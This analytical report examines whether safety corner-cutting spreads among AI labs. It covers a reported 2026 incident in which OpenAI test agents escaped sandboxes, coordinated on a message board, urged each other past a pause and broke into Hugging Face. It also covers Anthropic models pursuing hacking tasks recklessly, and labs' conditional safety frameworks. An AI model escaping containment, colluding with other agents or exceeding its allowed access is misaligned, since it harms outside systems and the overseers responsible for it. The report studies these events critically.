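| 19 July | Another alert flagged suspicious activity | They began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

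The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

The design of the tests contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it.

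It is less clear whether anyone cut corners. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, and the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, some of them previously unknown, which is different from somebody skipping a safety step. The advice of 27 June comes closest to corner-cutting. If OpenAI's rules required staff to stop a test once agents were communicating without permission, the on-call staff weakened a safety step. If the rules left the decision to them, they made a poor judgement. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't include the rule or the staff's reasons.

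OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. It had a reason to switch off filters that make a model refuse to hack, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have spoiled it. The company has since put more computing power into monitoring the agents' written reasoning, isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and reorganized its incident response. It is still reviewing how staff handled the early warnings, which is the question most relevant to corner-cutting.

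OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after its staff connected the company to the intrusion. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI published its full account about a month later. The pressure explains why OpenAI published an account, but not why it included the advice of 27 June. That detail is some of the best evidence in the record because OpenAI disclosed it even though it makes the company look worse.

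### A test connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

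OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, whereas at Anthropic the barrier was missing. It could have been missing because of an honest mistake, or because somebody skipped a check of the connection before the tests began. Skipping the check would be corner-cutting only if Anthropic's procedures required it.

Two labs had similar failures within months of each other, but this is poor evidence that one lab's carelessness influenced the other. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes containment as an industry-wide problem and says researchers think better security alone will not solve it. Models at several companies became good at hacking at about the same time, which would have exposed weak test environments everywhere.

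### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. The report is better evidence than the company's word alone, but it comes from three people who had very little time and were studying the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough outside investigation would need complete records, the freedom to rerun the models, and interviews with staff.

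Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI found that they influenced each other's reasoning and took on each other's goals. One agent paused because it recognized that it should not harm real systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most of the activity came from copies of one model whose training had rewarded cheating, so many agents might have cheated without any example. They also had no jobs or friendships to lose. These differences limit the comparison with colleagues who lead each other into breaking rules. The nearest human parallel is Ferrali's company, where employees passed on opportunities to collude. The agents used the board to spread methods as well as examples. Engineers could do the same, but the agents'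 behaviour is hardly evidence that they do.

### People who left and gave their names

Former employees' complaints about OpenAI go back several years. Jan Leike, who led its work on making AI systems follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left since, and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, believed resignations had decimated the safety staff. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, also left, and Fortune (2025) reported his warning that the labs were taking a very risky gamble. These statements show that senior people were worried at the time, but they don't show how OpenAI tests its models today.

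Two more researchers resigned in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She predicted that the advertising business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026), but did not describe rules already broken. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. His letter shows that the complaints are not only about OpenAI, but it is too vague to count as evidence of a skipped safety step.

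David Robinson's resignation essay, which *The Atlantic* published in October 2026, carries more weight because his job put him in a good position to see whether OpenAI's testing kept up with its launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches in three and a half years. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, and he called for safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power.

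Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The case for iterative deployment is that real use reveals problems that no laboratory test would find. Robinson accepts that OpenAI has thrived on trial and error, and the disagreement is over whether the next failure will still be small enough to learn from.

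Robinson also wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, but that they soon failed again. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report with long extracts from the essay, an alarm went off during a training run, but the system did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped the run by hand. OpenAI could confirm or deny this. The incident might show a slow response, or only that nobody had built an automatic shutdown.

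Most of Robinson's essay criticizes OpenAI's standards as too low rather than describing corner-cutting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

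Relying on people who left introduces a bias, because staff who are content with their lab's testing rarely write publicly about it. For example, suppose two labs each have 200 safety staff, and 10 people at one lab and 100 at the other think their lab is reckless. If only the angriest few resign and write about it, each lab might produce five essays, and a reader could not tell from them which lab had more worried staff.

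爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese report on Robinson, describes online critics who want anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to reveal how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. People who are already rich risk less by speaking up, but that doesn't make their claims false, and employees who still hold shares have a reason to stay quiet. The public record could therefore exaggerate the problems or leave many of them out.

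### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, days before Robinson's essay appeared, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust.

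The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

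Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging such a drastic step.

The dismissals could discourage people from reporting problems even if OpenAI was right to make them. Staff saw three colleagues lose their jobs and heard that contact with an outside evaluator was involved. An engineer who knows the details may conclude only that the company enforces its confidentiality rules, but one who doesn't may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. In the volunteer's dilemma, that would make speaking up seem riskier to everyone who knows about a skipped test. The three researchers fear such a chilling effect, but no survey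 of OpenAI's staff has measured it.

### What unnamed employees fear

Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people for *AI employees sound alarm*, an article on the news site Axios. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

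Two dozen sources carry more weight than one disgruntled employee, but readers cannot tell how many have worked with the models themselves and how many are repeating what they heard from the same few colleagues. Their claims are also mostly about what the models can do and what executives might decide, and an employee can believe a model is too dangerous to release even when every team follows every rule.

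Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face incident supports this. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the incident, so tests required only before a release would have come too late. Corner-cutting in training and internal testing could therefore matter as much as a rushed launch, and outsiders are even less likely to notice it.

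### Delays that cost something

The companies have also slowed down at times. OpenAI delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward, after the July break-in. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a model release over safety concerns, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports a pause in training. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

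These delays deserve more weight than promises, because a lab that waits may lose customers to its rivals. They are evidence against the idea that labs always put launch dates first. But the companies have said little about how long the delays lasted or what they achieved. OpenAI also delayed its training runs after a public scandal, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. Stopping a run over an early warning that nobody outside the lab knew about would be better evidence of a lab's safety culture, and OpenAI had the chance to do so on 27 June.

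The delays may still have made other teams more careful, though it is not known whether they did. In the littering experiments, people littered less after they saw someone pick up rubbish, and a halted training run is at least as visible to engineers.

### Are labs drifting like NASA?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI labs show the same pattern that preceded the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms and think all four are at work in AI labs. Following Vaughan, they believe organizations drift into danger while obeying their own rules. If so, looking for broken rules would miss much of the risk.

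The first mechanism is production pressure. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition makes safety work look like friction, so people who want to wait have to prove that a model is dangerous. Three of the four works they cite for this shift in the burden of proof date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show how labs make decisions now. Insiders provide better evidence. Robinson describes constant sprinting. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that a company post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The delays are evidence against this mechanism. Pressure surely exists, but the record does not show that it usually decides what happens. OpenAI's account of the July failures mentions no deadline, and staff may have restarted the tests after two days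 because they trusted the repair.

Barkett and colleagues call the second mechanism false assurance from prior success. Each model that a lab releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. The advice of 27 June may fit, since agents had been misusing the server for weeks without obvious harm, but nobody has reported that the on-call staff reasoned this way. Robinson's complaint also differs somewhat from this mechanism, because he describes a company that expects failures and plans to learn from them, whereas NASA took safe flights as proof that its seals were good enough. The mechanism is plausible, but it has the least direct support of the four.

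Structural secrecy, which kept NASA's senior reviewers from seeing most of the argument over the O-rings, has the most direct support. OpenAI's own account is stronger evidence than the public statements by former researchers that Barkett and colleagues mainly rely on. OpenAI reported that one team saw the message board in late May and responders saw it again on 27 June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what was happening. The company had no reason to invent this, but it is one episode at one lab, and a single bad handover could explain it.

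The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Oversight of the labs is weak, but there is little evidence that it has become weaker. Labs write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft. METR's short visit and the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR show how much outsiders depend on a lab's cooperation. But "erosion" implies that oversight used to be stronger, while Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic, and some of it is growing. California now has a law on frontier models, and 新智元 reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the OpenAI committee with final approval over safety decisions in September 2026.

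Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that three disasters cannot show how often drift leads to disaster, and that they have no "smoking gun". Resignations and revised policies could be signs of drift, or of organizations learning under difficult conditions. Staff at AI labs also talk about these dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did, although awareness may not help much if the pressures stay the same.

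### Copying or shared pressure?

Nothing in this record shows that one employee or team broke a safety rule because they had seen another do it. Few of the episodes establish that anyone broke a rule. The clearest case of a lab admitting it departed from its written policy is a small one, Anthropic's late and incomplete evaluations in 2024, and the company did not suggest that anyone had copied anyone else.

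The closest case to one decision leading to another is OpenAI's choice not to stop the test in June, followed by the quick restart in July. But the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board, so they were probably not following the June precedent. Poor communication explains these events better than imitation does.

Shared pressure has more support than copying as an explanation, because people in different jobs, companies and years have complained about speed. But they may have influenced each other. A researcher who reads a famous resignation letter can adopt its explanation for their own frustrations, so similar complaints are not necessarily independent evidence. Pressure also does not rule out copying, which would leave few public traces even if it were common, because a team that ran fewer tests after seeing others cut corners would have no reason to announce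 it.

OpenAI's internal records could provide a better test. If the decision of 27 June influenced other staff, those who knew about it should have let more of their own suspicious tests continue than those who did not, even when the alerts were equally serious. Outsiders cannot make that comparison, but the labs publish dated safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether labs revise these after new safety findings, as they would if they were learning, or after competitors' moves.

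## Do AI labs loosen their rules when rivals do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety frameworks to account for what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. A rival's lapse sometimes leads a company to defend a rule instead. When companies do loosen their rules, they may be copying each other's shortcuts, as colleagues do, but they may also be reacting to the same race for customers. There are too few frontier labs to separate these explanations statistically, so the best evidence is the order of events and the reasons the companies gave.

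### How one lapse could become six

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a simple model to show that a small difference between two crowds can decide whether a riot breaks out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Thresholds differ because people have different things to gain and lose. Joining also gets safer as the crowd grows, since the police can't arrest everyone.

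A lab considering dropping an expensive safety step is in a similar position. As more rivals drop it, the lab may lose more business by keeping it and will attract less criticism for dropping it too. Suppose six labs all run a month-long test before each release. Lab A has a threshold of 0, so it drops the test whatever the others do. Lab B has a threshold of 1, so it drops the test once one other lab has. Lab C has a threshold of 2, and so on up to lab F, with 5. After A drops the test, the others follow in turn until all six have dropped it.

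If B's threshold is 2 instead of 1, A still drops the test, but B and C both wait for a second lab to drop it. None does, so the other five labs keep the test.

Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by round t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r. If we count labs instead of shares, the original six have F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(5) = 6. Raising B's threshold lowers F(1) to 1, so the spread stops at one lab.

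Five of the six labs are the same in both groups, and the average threshold rises only from 2.5 to about 2.7. Yet an outsider would probably call the first group a reckless industry and the second a responsible one with a single rogue member. Granovetter warns against inferring people's attitudes from what the group ends up doing. In the first group, for example, Lab F dropped the test but would have kept it if even one other lab had.

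Granovetter also considered crowds in which people give their friends' behaviour extra weight. If B sees A as its main competitor and counts A's decision double, A's decision alone meets B's threshold of 2, and all six labs again drop the test. In his simulations of 100 people, though, friendships rarely spread the stalled riot beyond five or ten people. They usually broke up the complete riot, most often leaving one rioter, because it depended on a long chain in which each person waited for exactly one more.

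Chance can also restart the spread after it stalls. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in the group's makeup. Labs release several models a year, so B might eventually skip the test for an unrelated reason, such as a broken test program. Two labs would then have dropped it, which is enough for C to drop it too, and the rest would follow.

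Granovetter's model doesn't explain why people have the thresholds they do, and in its simple version nobody who has joined ever leaves. It assumes that everyone sees what everyone else does, whereas labs see each other's system cards but not each other's test records. In the model, a violation can only encourage more violations, although focus theory predicts that a lone offender may make others more careful. Six labs could also drop a test in the same month because of the same shortage of computing power, without reacting to each other. And labs can act on what they expect a rival to do, while people in the model respond only to what others have already done.

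Labs also differ from a crowd in that they write some of their thresholds down.

### OpenAI's clause

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical one could open a new route. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

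Suppose OpenAI's filters have to block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its standard to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether that adds meaningfully to the danger. A third lab with the same clause could follow it down, but neither could go below 50% unless the rival did first. The clause therefore stops careful labs from undercutting each other in turn, but lets the least careful lab set the minimum for all of them.

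Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI must announce changes it makes under the marginal-risk clause, but not these routine judgements, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without any public notice.

According to Fortune, the new framework split safety and security experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. It has stayed in use for a long time by the industry's standards. In May 2026, OpenAI said in a separate document about its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the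 company's new model Astra its first Critical rating, for hacking ability, and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI wrote in that framework that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. If it released no new version before September, it did not meet that expectation.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to putting adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released more dangerous models, which implied that it would pause if it could not. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a safety roadmap, which it describes as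 a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, not because one had just dropped a safeguard.

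Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave further reasons for it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a strict commitment works well when the goal is difficult but achievable. The old policy got many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts the company would have managed this otherwise. But for more capable models, people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without something like a long pause.

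He also thinks the threat of a pause was distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic's policy would have required it to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model was past one of the higher danger levels. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also lists this incentive as the company's second justification.

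Karnofsky works for Anthropic and has reason to defend the change, but this part of his account is credible because it is unflattering. He also describes how corner-cutting can start without any bad example to follow. When a rule is very burdensome to obey, people have a motive to weaken the test that would trigger it. Removing the penalty reduces that motive but also removes the protection the penalty was meant to provide.

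Anthropic still ties some commitments to its competitors, though in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets out three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, again delaying if necessary.
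- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In the six-lab example, one careless lab among the other five would be enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to match competitors. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it hasn't promised to.

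### Google's condition, and where the idea came from

Google set its own condition in February 2025, two months before OpenAI. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google says that whether it adopts the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was vital for all frontier developers to work together on stronger security.

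| Company and version | Where it starts | What rivals' behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its own tests and safeguards | It may not adopt them if others don't |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risks | It may lower them, on conditions, if a rival's are weaker |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Safeguards it expects to achieve alone | It will do more, and delay if needed, if it leads or if all its competitors are careful |

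The idea is older than any of these documents, though their dates would also fit the labs copying each other, with Google going first. Karnofsky worked with METR on its original proposal for such policies in 2023, and he quotes a passage from it about careful developers slowing down while careless ones race ahead. METR suggested that a company could in some circumstances continue its work if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

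Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's new policy requires an admission that blunt. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment and judge that it adds little risk. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. METR's exception would have required a company to say something much more damaging about itself, which would have discouraged it from using the exception lightly.

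Google's framework has since become stricter in at least one respect. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the version published in April 2026, reports that this version raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. According to the review, the new governance section is thin and outside accountability is limited.

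### Is a rival's lapse a good excuse?

Clauses that let a lab loosen its rules when rivals do are easiest to defend when criminals can choose between models. If one company's model will explain how to make a weapon, a second company protects few people by refusing. The second company may also lose customers, along with money and influence it could have used to make the industry safer.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the lab's own model. A rival's badly isolated test environment did not make it safer for OpenAI's agents to escape from theirs. When each lab's experiments could go wrong independently, every additional careless lab adds to the risk. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, so the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would have to exclude most cases where the danger comes from the lab's own model.

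Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If so, those companies don't feel threatened by each other's accidents as American nuclear operators did. He may be right, but he doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check.

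In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic compared Anthropic's reasoning to a driver telling a police officer that "everyone was speeding last night", and thought it would be hard for the company to promote standards it doesn't follow. Another argued that "cautious" describes a company's behavior, so a careful lab that speeds up to keep pace with a careless one is no longer careful. The same critic warned that if no company has to show that its models are low-risk before release, not showing it becomes standard practice across the industry. This prediction about the descriptive norm is plausible, because a lab under pressure could no longer point to a competitor that had promised more.

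*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. One participant in the discussion said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it did not. People who chose to work there because of that impression have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

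Openly changing a rule isn't corner-cutting as defined here, but it can affect how staff treat the remaining rules, because it shows them what their leaders consider a good reason for doing less. OpenAI's clause attaches strict conditions to that reason, but an engineer who hears that a rival shipped without a test may remember only the reason. Nobody has studied whether this happens.

### The missing system cards of 2025

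System cards allow a more direct test, because outsiders can see whether a lab has published one. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. Between February and July 2025, labs released several models with the report late or missing.

| Model | Release in 2025 | When the report appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early February | About three weeks later |
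| xAI's Grok 3 | February | None |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Mid-April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later |

The companies gave different explanations for what looks like a collapsing norm. Google called its March release experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* notes that critics saw a loss of transparency. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish test results for "major deployments", so whether it broke its own rule depends on whether GPT-4.1 was one. None of these companies cited a competitor's missing report as its reason, though a company would be unlikely to admit that.

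xAI is a poor example of a lab abandoning a practice, because it had published no such report for Grok 3 either. It had, however, missed its own deadline of May 2025 for finishing its safety framework. When it released Grok 4 without a report, researchers at competing labs objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major labs, while acknowledging that those labs' own practices had problems. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. As xAI had not published the results, outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were.

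xAI published a report on Grok 4 and a finished safety framework on 20 August 2025. Reports on Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 followed that autumn. The objections may have helped, in the same way that seeing somebody pick up litter reduces littering. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had agreed to follow the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The law could account for the timing just as well.

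The researchers' criticism is still good evidence of an injunctive norm. Barak objected even though OpenAI had recently published one report late and another not at all. The criticism is weaker evidence that the norm has much force, since a researcher risks little by criticizing a competitor. Barak would have risked more by publicly objecting to OpenAI's own missing report.

### What the labs publish now

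The practice of publishing reports survived, and since January 2026 California has required it of large developers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days after the Critical rating, is more than 70 pages long. It includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a section on unintended communication between agents, the problem that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic publishes system cards and longer risk reports. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose when it has removed material from the public version. In November 2025, Google published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed under its safety framework.

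Longer reports don't necessarily mean better testing, and the companies still differ widely on safety overall. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The grades are now a year old and cover much more than system cards, but they suggest that xAI was still behind the others despite its new reports.

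### Copying, pressure or defence?

Shared pressure best explains why labs loosened their written frameworks. The companies make much the same argument, that one lab's restraint achieves little unless others join in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* extends this argument to the pace of development and calls for collective action among labs combined with government intervention. The argument is convenient for companies that want to keep developing AI, but METR's proposal included it before any of them had loosened a rule.

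The timing also suggests that Anthropic didn't simply copy its rivals. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for Anthropic's change for about a year, so he probably started before OpenAI published its clause. His colleagues may still have found the change easier to accept once OpenAI and Google had made their own commitments conditional. Some of Anthropic's other changes had nothing to do with rivals. In May 2025, for example, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the threats in question did not depend on such insiders.

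Pressure and copying are hard to separate because Granovetter's thresholds can reflect either, and the resulting cascade is the same. A lab might drop a test after two rivals do because it now considers the test unnecessary, or because the delay would now put it too far behind.

Six months after Anthropic gave up its promise, however, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused some work and slowed the model down, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. A lab that took its own rule seriously would do this even while competitors carried on. But the delay was short, with the system card following less than a month later, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face scandal.

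The Grok 4 episode is the best example of people defending a norm after somebody broke it, but the new European rules make it impossible to say how much the defence achieved. The late reports earlier that year could have come from labs copying each other, rushing, or deciding separately which models warranted a report.

OpenAI's clause could eventually provide clearer evidence. To use it, the company has to announce that it is lowering its safeguards and show that they are still stronger than the rival's. OpenAI does not appear to have made such an announcement yet.

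## Which measures could stop corner-cutting from spreading in AI labs?

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's lapse justifies lowering its own safeguards. Since 2025, lawmakers and officials have tried to give other people more say over safety at the labs, by protecting employees who report problems and calling for incident reports and outside audits. Most of these measures affect something that seems to influence whether engineers copy each other's corner-cutting, such as how risky it is to speak up or whether colleagues see anyone correct a lapse, though none was designed to stop copying. No one appears to have tested them in an AI lab, so predictions about their effects rest on evidence from streets, hospitals and other companies.

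### Who can safely report ten blank rows?

In California, an employee's protection depends on whether the lab's published framework requires the twenty tests. If it does, shipping after ten breaks the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, concludes that the state then protects any employee who reports the violation to the authorities.

If twenty was required only by the team's plan, there may be no violation to report. In that case, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. This is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That would be hard to argue from blank rows, which show only that nobody has checked whether the model is dangerous.

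The protection for reporting a danger also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that this could mean everyone who works on information security or just part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The act does not protect contractors. Labs often hire them to test models, so a contractor could easily be the one who notices that a model got one attempt at each task instead of a hundred.

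The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who reports a problem gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

Anonymity makes speaking up less risky. The quarterly reports could also reduce structural secrecy, since they reach directors without passing through every layer of management. But colleagues don't see an anonymous report, so they don't learn from it what others disapprove of unless the lab announces what happened next.

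If the company dismisses someone who made a protected report, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and that doubt alone may keep some of them from speaking up.

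The act's new protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who raised a concern only with METR would probably have no claim under the act. The fine for retaliation is also small, at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. LawAI expects lawsuits, in which employees can win damages, to be a stronger deterrent.

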